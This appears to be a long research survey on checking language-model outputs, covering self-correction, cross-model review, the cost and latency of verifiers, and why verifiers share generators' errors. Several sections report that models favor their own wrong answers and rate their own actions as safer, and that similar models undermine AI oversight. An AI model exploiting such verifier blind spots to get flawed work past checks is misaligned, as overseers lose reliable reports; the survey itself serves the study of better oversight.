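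Planted errors show that a model can fail to correct a mistake even when it has the knowledge to do so. Presenting errors as part of the user's message helped much less when the models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected. In Tsui's tests, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors when they were presented this way. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the rest. Instructions to look for errors, or tools for testing the work, could help them catch more.

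Tsui attributes the gap to training data, because developers rarely train ordinary chat models on examples of self-correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples, many of which included corrections, reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models learn from many such examples and showed little or no gap, so the problem may be much smaller in current models that reason at length before answering.

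A related bias affects judgments of finished work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer and more correct when the context presented the actions as their own.

### A fresh session or a different model?

If the conversation causes the problem, the same model should review better in a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A single review in the original session scored 27.1% and a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

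A fresh session showed a clear advantage only over repeated reviews in the original session. The comparison may understate the value of a fresh session, because the fresh reviewer did not see the original request. The evidence is also weak because Song had to exclude one set of original-session reviews whose records could not be verified.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) asked models from other developers to review the same material. The strongest, GPT-5.4, did not score significantly higher than the original model in a fresh session, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher either.

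A separate critic can make different kinds of mistakes. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad problems, of which it solved 52. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. All reviewers saw only the problem and the last part of the solution, so they differed in model but not in context. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the published rejection rates.

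| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Correct answers accepted (β) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as the generator | 15% | 65% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 98% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 100% | 52% |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer is statistically significant. The 6-point gain with the generator's own model as the reviewer is not, and neither is the difference between the two gains. The difference in false alarms is much clearer. The generator's own model rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one. The generator kept its answer in 15 of those 18 cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, approved almost everything. Using it doubled the number of tokens without changing any final answers.

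Which reviewer is better depends on what happens to rejected work. When the same model reviewed the answers, 34 of the 41 it accepted were correct (83%), compared with 51 of 72 (71%) for gpt-oss-20b. The same model, as the stricter reviewer, could be more useful in a pipeline that discards rejected answers and starts again. False alarms are more dangerous when the generator has to act on each complaint. The comparison is slightly unfair to gpt-oss-20b, because a usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted these as acceptances.

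Finding an error doesn't guarantee fixing it. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that when a model flagged a wrong answer, its replacement was usually wrong too. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones on one task, yet their accuracy barely changed. A critic that can run the work has an advantage here. For example, the log line that broke MiniMax's search pattern gave the agent a precise fault to reproduce and a way to test each fix.

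### Training a model to check itself

Self-checking may also be poor because developers mostly train models to produce answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Each model solved a problem several times, and a program labeled the answers by comparing them with the known result. The model then received a problem with one of its answers and earned a reward for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half the training answers were correct and half wrong, so a model could not do well by accepting every answer.

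For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same models only to solve problems, then tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

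Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking to the same degree. In this test, that was true of the two smaller models, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at checking. The gap might therefore disappear at larger sizes.

Training models to check solutions also made them better at solving problems. The largest model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained only to check and 38.9% when trained only to solve, but the check-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the score to 40.3%. When asked to continue partial solutions containing planted mistakes, models trained to check reached the right answer more often, which suggests that they had learned to correct errors in text presented as their own reasoning.

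This result weakens the case for a separate critic when developers can train the generator on reliable answers. The experiment covered only mathematics and did not compare the trained models with a separate critic. It depended on an answer key, which is harder to provide for work such as designing software or summarizing documents.

### Writing the checks in advance

A component separate from the generator can also set the criteria for checking before any work exists. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, VeriMAP. A planner divides a task into parts and writes checks for each one, either as Python code or as written instructions for a model. A cheaper model does the work, and every check must pass before the next part begins. After three failed attempts, the planner receives a record of them and writes a new plan.

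One mathematics problem shows how this can help. It asks whether some number *x* is never a solution of

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0,

whatever the value of *a*. The working agent rearranged the equation to give *a* as a fraction, then looked for values of *x* that made the denominator zero. It found 2 and −2. A generic verifier accepted both because both make the denominator zero. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that puts each candidate back into the original equation. With *x* = −2 all the terms cancel, so −2 is always a solution. The check failed, and the agent corrected its answer to 2.

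With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini carrying out the tasks, VeriMAP scored higher on all five benchmarks than a similar team with a generic verifier. Its scores were about 12 points higher on hard programming tasks (40.5% vs. 28.4%) and olympiad problems (41.2% vs. 29.0%), but only 0.6 points higher on questions that require searching several documents. VeriMAP's lead over a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools was smaller, at 4 points on the programming tasks (where the single agent scored 36.5%) and 0.4 points on the olympiad problems (40.8%).

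VeriMAP's planned checks were stricter than the generic verifier. On the hard programming benchmark, the generic verifier wrongly accepted results on 71.6% of tasks, compared with 23.0% for VeriMAP. But VeriMAP rejected correct results on 21.6% of tasks, which the generic verifier never did. On the olympiad problems, VeriMAP still accepted wrong answers on 55.4% of tasks.

The results also depend on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on the document questions, compared with 79.0% for the team with the generic verifier and 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is good at a task, writing a good plan for others may be harder than doing the task.

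## What does checking cost in money and time?

A strict verifier such as VeriMAP's catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. Checking therefore adds the money and time spent running the verifier, redoing the wrong work it catches, and redoing the correct work it rejects.

### When does a check pay for itself?

Let *e* be the generator's error rate (1 − *p* in the earlier formulas), *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *c* the cost of running the check, and *r* the cost of redoing the work. The natural unit for *L*, *c* and *r* is one generation, the cost of producing the work once.

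The verifier catches an error with probability *e*(1 − α), and each catch avoids the loss *L*. It rejects correct work with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − β). Both kinds of rejection lead to a redo, so checking pays when

*e*(1 − α)*L* > *c* + *r*[*e*(1 − α) + (1 − *e*)(1 − β)].

Suppose a generator is wrong 5% of the time, and its verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs (α = 0.2) and 95% of correct ones (β = 0.95). A check costs 0.2 generations and a redo costs one. The verifier catches an error in 4% of cases and rejects correct work in 4.75%, so checking and redoing cost an average of 0.2 + 0.0875 = 0.2875 generations per output. Dividing by 0.04, the share of cases in which an error is caught, shows that checking is worthwhile if an uncaught error costs more than about 7 generations. About 54% of the rejected outputs are correct.

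This is a first-order estimate because it assumes that redone work is always right and needs no second check. Zhao and colleagues derive the exact cost of retrying until the verifier accepts, which is (1 + *c*)/*q* per step, where *q* is again the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. With that cost and the errors that still get through included, the threshold is about 8 generations.

Losing 7 or 8 generations is not much in a long pipeline. An error in the first of 20 steps wastes about 20 generations if it forces a complete rerun, not counting any harm outside the pipeline.

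The result depends heavily on the cost of a check, and 0.2 is low for a verifier that reasons at length. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra give yes-or-no verdicts on short arithmetic steps, each check used 0.874 times as many tokens as a solution. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a much more elaborate verifier that used 8.5 times as many output tokens as a solution. With these ratios, the threshold in the example rises to about 24 generations for the first verifier and 215 for the second.

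### Better generators and higher stakes

A better generator makes the same verifier harder to justify.

| Generator's error rate | Loss needed to justify checking | Rejections that hit correct work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 generations | 20% |
| 5% | 7 generations | 54% |
| 1% | 32 generations | 86% |
| 0.1% | 313 generations | 98% |

When the error rate is lower, a check has fewer errors to catch, but its price and the number of correct outputs it rejects barely change. At an error rate of 1%, even a free check would be worth running only if an uncaught error cost at least as much as about 7 generations, because of the correct work the check sends back.

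A verifier is more useful when the generator is often wrong. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested one on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, where about 60% of the results were wrong. The verifier used the same model as the agent, read only the end of the conversation, and could not look at the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so only 16% of its rejections were of correct results. With the example's prices for checks and redos, this verifier would pay for itself if letting a wrong result through cost as much as 1.7 generations, even though it catches a smaller share of wrong results than the example's verifier and rejects a larger share of correct ones.

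The check itself cost less than one cent per task, but Zhang, Xu and Chen did not count the losses from withholding correct results, and nothing repaired the results it rejected. The verdict also came after the agent had acted, so a rejection could leave a mistaken refund in place.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that the extra cost of a stronger check should not exceed the expected loss it prevents. In the 5% example, lowering α from 0.20 to 0.05 catches errors in another 0.75% of outputs. If an uncaught error costs 20 generations and a redo costs one, each additional catch saves 19 generations, so the stronger check should add no more than 0.0075 × 19, or about 0.14 generations, to the cost of each check.

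Checking can stop being worthwhile when the stakes are high enough, because an agent can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an imperfect check is useful only when its verdict could change the decision. In the 5% example, 1.1% of accepted work is still wrong. If an error would cost more than about 91 times as much as declining, the agent should decline even after the verifier accepts, so paying for the check wastes money.

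### Why the slowest runs suffer most

Checks run in series take the sum of their times, while checks run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. Suppose an output needs five checks, each of which usually takes 10 seconds but takes 60 seconds one time in ten. Running all five in series takes 75 seconds on average. In parallel, there is a 41% chance that at least one is slow, so the average wait is about 30 seconds. However, running them in parallel means paying for all five, whereas a series could stop at the first rejection.

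Retries affect the slowest runs far more than the average. In the 5% example, they raise the average only to 1.1 attempts, but about 9% of steps take at least twice as long as the rest. The effect is much larger on a hard step that the generator gets right 10% of the time, where the same verifier accepts 27.5% of attempts. Half of the runs pass within three attempts, but about one in a hundred needs 15 or more.

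A single check can also take much longer than the work it checks. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of verifier, including debates between models and critiques by a larger model. In the worst cases, one verifier multiplied the time for a step by 28.9 and its cost by 53.2. The generator was a small model with 8 billion parameters, so these extremes are a poor guide to the ratio for a large one.

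### Cheaper checks, and fewer of them

The simplest way to save time and money is to run program checks first and call a model only for work that passes them. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) estimates that a program check takes microseconds and a model's judgment takes seconds. Its example is a rule that material conflicts of interest must be disclosed within three days. A program can check whether the deadline was met, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If a developer leaves that decision to a program, the program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the mistake will repeat silently in every run.

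*HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking citations with a language model costs about 100 times as much as checking them with rule-based tools. It concluded that the model is worth the money mainly where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the citations it flags.

A small model can also do the checking, as with the inexpensive critic in the coding experiments of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to score each action that a coding agent proposes. The agent takes the action if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The table compares this method with more expensive ones on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with costs given as multiples of the cost without a verifier.

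| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Small model, alternatives at under 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Agent's own model, alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Three full attempts, agent's own model picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The costs also leave out the small model that scores every action, which the researchers ran locally and counted as free. The evidence against comparing alternatives at every step is stronger, because doing so more than tripled the cost and brought almost no improvement.

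Checking only some steps leaves errors in the others, so the choice of steps matters. Ro and colleagues planted faults in single steps of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misread instruction can spoil everything that follows. Later steps often repaired faults in the middle, but steps that combined many inputs were also vulnerable. When the budget covers only two checks, their system therefore checks the first and last steps.

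The verifier can also check at regular intervals. Zhao and colleagues show that if a rejection sends the agent back to the last accepted point, the cheapest interval is about √(*c*/*e*) steps when errors are rare and the verifier is perfect. Here *c* is the cost of a check relative to a solution call, and *e* is the error rate per step. For GPT-6 Astra's arithmetic, with *e* = 4.9% and *c* = 0.874, their exact formula gives an interval of about four steps. A 16-step calculation then costs the equivalent of about 24 solution calls, compared with 32 if the verifier checks every step and 38 if it checks only the end.

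In the test, checking every four steps used the fewest calls, 25.2, of any policy that kept failures below 10%. It failed once in 100 calculations, while about half of the unchecked calculations failed. A program that made no mistakes did the checking, so the test confirms the choice of interval but doesn't measure how well a model would check. The advantage of waiting also disappears if checking four steps takes four times as much work as checking one, as it may when a model has to read them all.

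### Continuing while the check runs

A pipeline can reduce the delay from checking by starting the next steps before the verdict arrives. Sherlock does this and, if the verifier changes the output, discards the later work and restarts from the corrected version. The expected waste is the chance of a change multiplied by the cost of the work started in the meantime. If the verifier changes 20% of outputs and the pipeline has started two further steps, each costing 1.2 generations including its check, the waste averages 0.48 generations.

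This shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22% on instruction-following tasks, 31% on mathematics and 49% on programming. The slowest 1% of runs also took about half as long as before on instruction-following and programming, but were only 5.5% shorter on mathematics.

Working ahead is safe only if the pipeline can undo the later steps. It can discard a draft, but not an email it has sent. The pipeline also needs a way to tell whether a revision matters. Ro and colleagues found that quick text comparisons could often recognize equivalent answers to instructions but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Sherlock always starts again on those two kinds of task.

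### When to stop retrying

A cap on retries shortens the slowest runs but leaves unsolved some tasks that another attempt would have solved. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) argues that when many tasks share a budget, those of middling difficulty should get the most attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the *k*th attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ to the chance of success. If an attempt is worth its cost only when it adds at least 5 percentage points, a task with *p* = 0.9 should get two attempts, one with *p* = 0.5 should get four, and one with *p* = 0.02 should get none. With a very large budget, however, the hardest tasks get the most attempts. The rule requires an estimate of each task's difficulty, and the calculation assumes that the pipeline detects success when it occurs.

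### A team of critics in financial analysis

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of a commercial system with more than 50 specialized agents. A planner sets the acceptance criteria, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run code to analyze the data. Critics, which use models from a different provider than the code writers, can reject the code, the charts or the final output. Rejected work goes back for another try.

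The company counted what happened in 522 customer sessions.

| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Sessions it resolved |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no critic objected | 522 | 130 |
| Code critic | 392 | 337 (86.0%) |
| Chart critic | 392 | 7 (1.8%) |
| Output critic | 48 | 7 (14.6%) |

Users rejected the results of the remaining 41 sessions, or 7.9%. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual accounting cases. They regard this as the lowest failure rate automated checking can practically reach, because a fourth critic as effective as the output critic would save only about six more sessions. A critic with different information, such as one that asks the user what an ambiguous request meant, might still save more.

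The paper presents the percentages as catch rates and infers that 75% of first attempts contained errors. Both claims assume that every objection was justified. Nobody labeled the rejected drafts as right or wrong, so the false-reject rate is unknown, and some of the 337 sessions may have started with correct code. Users may also have accepted wrong results.

In the 392 sessions with retries, the retries accounted for 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time. The retries added 63% to the price of the first attempts. These figures exclude the critics' work on those first attempts, so the full cost of checking was higher. Sessions that needed six or more extra rounds were 28% of the total but used 68% of the retry credits.

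In a separate test, the team had to match nine invoices against a company's expense records. It found the correct discrepancy in 18 of 20 trials, averaging 4.2 minutes. A single agent took one to two minutes and was right in 6 of 10 trials. The samples are small, and the team also had a planner and specialized tools. Still, running the single agent more times would not easily have closed the gap, because if its attempts were independent, at least two out of three would be right only 65% of the time.

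### More attempts or more checking?

For many reasoning problems, a limited budget is better spent on more attempts than on checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among a model's solutions. One was to take the most common answer. The other was to have a model write several assessments of each solution and choose the solution with the best average score.

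The verifier looked better when the comparison counted only solutions, because it matched the vote with a quarter as many. But each solution came with 32 assessments, each up to twice as long as a solution, so one checked solution could take as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. The table shows how much more computation the verifier needed than the vote to match the vote's best score and to beat it.

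| Model and test | To match voting | To beat voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school competition problems | 8 times | 128 times, for a 3.8% gain |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, the same problems | 64 times | 512 times, for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama-3.3-70B, the same problems | 4 times | 64 times, for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, 2025 olympiad qualifier | 4 times | 16 times, for a 2.5% gain |

Voting was better on small compute budgets but stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier helped most on hard problems. These models are now old, and a better verifier would change the budget at which verification overtakes voting. In the same study, training the small Llama model to verify reduced the computation it needed by a factor of up to 16.

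For budgets large enough to include a verifier, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of assessments per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. Ten times the budget should therefore go to about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many assessments of each. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) divided a budget of 36 units between separate solutions and candidates for each step, and also found that a mixture worked best, usually six to nine solutions with four to six candidates per step.

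A more recent comparison, by Gupta and colleagues, is less conclusive. Their verifier rewrites an answer as a series of small justified steps, has models judge each step, and certifies the answer or declines to. On 100 graduate-level science questions, it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were correct. Eight plain attempts per question used about as many output tokens as the verifier. On the 35 questions where those attempts agreed most, 82.9% of the answers were correct. The difference could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from −8 to +19 points. Thirty attempts per question used 1.57 times as many total tokens as the verifier, and 92.7% of the accepted answers were correct, covering 41% of the questions.

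Much of the verifier's budget did not go toward judging answers. In a diagnostic run with a weaker setup, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion ended because the system could not rewrite the answer in a valid form, so no judge evaluated it.

Voting rarely works for patches or reports, so a verifier has to choose among the attempts. A verifier that chooses badly can lose most of the benefit of the extra attempts. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, at least one of MiniMax-M2.7's three attempts was correct on 82.2% of the coding tasks, but the attempt the model chose was correct on only 75.9%.

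## Why do verifiers miss the errors that generators make?

Generators and verifiers are often trained on similar data and work in similar ways, so whatever causes a generator to make a mistake may also cause the verifier to accept it.

Two verifiers show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each accepts a share *m* of wrong outputs, and a wrong output gets through only if both accept it. If ρ is their error correlation, the share that gets through is

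*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The table gives the results when each verifier misses 10% of errors.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

A generator and a single verifier can also make the same errors, so α can be higher on the generator's real errors than on planted ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore recommends measuring verifiers on the generator's wrong outputs.

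Errors can coincide for several reasons, which the timezone patch can illustrate:

- **Shared training data:** both models may have learned from code that uses a date function which drops the offset.
- **Shared reasoning habits:** both may test a time zone ahead of universal time and never one behind it.
- **A shared reading of an ambiguous task:** both may assume that "keep the offset" refers to the stored file, when the user meant the display.
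- **The generator's account:** a comment in the patch may say that negative offsets now work, and the verifier may believe it without testing.
- **Difficulty:** the bug may appear only in the hour when the clocks change, which almost any reviewer could overlook.

### Models accept their own mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and verifiers. The nine tasks included Sudoku, logic problems, matrix multiplication, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge.

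They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, 70% of all outputs and 91% of accepted ones were correct, so the gain is 21 percentage points. Verifier gain is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, with no limit on attempts. In experiments with real retries, it predicted the improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

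Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but were slightly stricter with wrong answers from other families.

One reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of the older Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. An error that remains has already passed one check by the same model, so a second check is less likely to find it.

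The gains from using a different family also depended on how different the models were. The researchers used a text-comparison model to score how similar the two models' solutions were in 108 cross-family solver-verifier pairs. When the solutions were more alike, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and its gain was smaller. Some of these families were related, because the DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further. An unrelated verifier might therefore add more than the averages suggest.

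In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models favor their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Each judgment took place in a fresh session, and the verifier was not told which model had written the answer.

The researchers accounted for differences in how lenient verifiers were, how convincing each generator's errors were and how hard questions were to judge. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 times (Lingshu-7B) and 8.53 times (MedGemma-1.5-4B) as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% and 90% of its own, respectively.

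Jin and colleagues tested whether models favor their own correct and wrong answers equally by having them judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favored their own correct answers, but their preference for their own wrong answers was 7.1 points stronger on average (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The difference varied widely between models, and two of them, Phi-4 and MedGemma, had a weaker preference for their wrong answers than for their correct ones.

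Seeing the proposed answer doesn't explain most of these failures. In a follow-up test, the models answered the same questions again without seeing their 1,503 earlier wrong answers. Only 8% of the new answers were correct, and about three-quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. So hiding the generator's answer is not enough if the verifier would make the same mistake on its own.

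Asking a narrower question worked better. When a model's second answer disagreed with the one it had accepted, the researchers asked the model to name a visible feature that would distinguish the two. A fresh session of the same model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

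A verifier from another developer should make errors less like the generator's, but the two models' errors will still be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

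On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Models with different brand names may also be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

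When a judge model's answers serve as the answer key for another model, these shared errors are marked correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA:

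(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The score is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 when they always agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

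Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models, scoring each one against models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Some of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that correctly answer a mislabeled question appear to share an error. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models, since they make the fewest real errors.

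In a separate experiment, nine models judged answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

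### What does a different model add?

Different models still find some errors that others miss. In Song's test on the material with 150 planted errors, two fresh-session reviews by the generator's own model together found 64. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85, or 56.7%.

This improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The generator's model found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the comparison used the highest count.

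The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, the generator's model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent.

The generator's own model scored higher at reviewing code, while models from other developers scored higher at reviewing technical documents. Gaps in the other developers' models' knowledge sometimes led to false alarms, such as reports that a real feature or tool did not exist.

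*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more consistent advantage. When DeepSeek-V3.2 produced candidate answers, selecting among them by agreement with models from other families gave better answers than using DeepSeek's own judgment on all seven benchmarks. But the test compared several models with one, so the number of models may explain part of the advantage.

Mixing model families does not remove shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that mixed panels using the same prompt were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

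Part of the reason may be that the models interpret the task the same way. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items came from judges choosing the label "contradiction" too readily. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a commercial model sold as a cheaper and faster judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even though their instructions warned them not to read the grading criteria too literally. They may have done so anyway, missed the human graders' unwritten conventions, or learned the same assumptions as Jev in training. The data could not separate these causes. If the criteria leave out a convention, replacing the judge won't supply it, so the developer needs to add it to the criteria.

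### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A better generator makes fewer errors, but those that remain can be harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

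To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

This greatly reduces what a verifier can contribute. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions. By Aksu's formula, acceptance multiplies the odds that the weak generator's solution is correct by 0.95/0.32, or about 3. For the strong generator, the multiplier is only about 1.1, so acceptance adds almost no information.

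With GPT-4o as the verifier, checking therefore helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, it reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. For strong generators, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did, so a stronger verifier did not restore the benefit.

These models are all old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But a developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the same verifier still cannot assume that α has stayed the same.

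### Program checks also make clustered errors

Programs that check answers don't share a model's training, but their errors can still occur together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied programs that score mathematical answers during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how each answer's score compares with the group's average. If the program's errors were independent, using more answers would help average them out.

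Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. For *k* answers with error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With *k* = 8 and ρ = 0.53, this gives about 1.7, so the eight answers protected against the checker's errors less than two independent ones would have.

The form of the answer probably explains some of this. A checker may reject a correct answer because it doesn't recognize an equivalent form, and a model often writes its answers to the same problem in the same way. The correlation was close to zero for answers with written units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. But the eight answers were also to the same problem, and Xin did not separate the effect of their form from the effect of the problem's difficulty.

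### Shared difficulty or shared causes?

Two verifiers can miss the same errors even when they share only the cases they judge. Suppose their verdicts on any given output are independent. Each verifier has a 2% chance of missing the error in nine out of ten wrong outputs, and an 82% chance in the remaining tenth. Each misses 10% of errors overall, but both miss 6.8%, almost seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all wrong outputs. Replacing one verifier with an equally capable model wouldn't help if that model found the same cases hard. The verifier would need more information, such as a test result.

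Question difficulty may also explain much of the evidence that models prefer their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models with a stronger preference for their own text were also better at recognizing it. But a model tends to answer badly on questions it finds hard, and its judgments on those questions are also unreliable, so it can choose a bad answer it wrote without recognizing the answer as its own.

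*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by reproducing experiments from four well-known papers. It estimated the effect of uncertainty from judgments in which none of the answers was the judge's own. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. With that effect removed, half of the reported preferences were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of bias remained.

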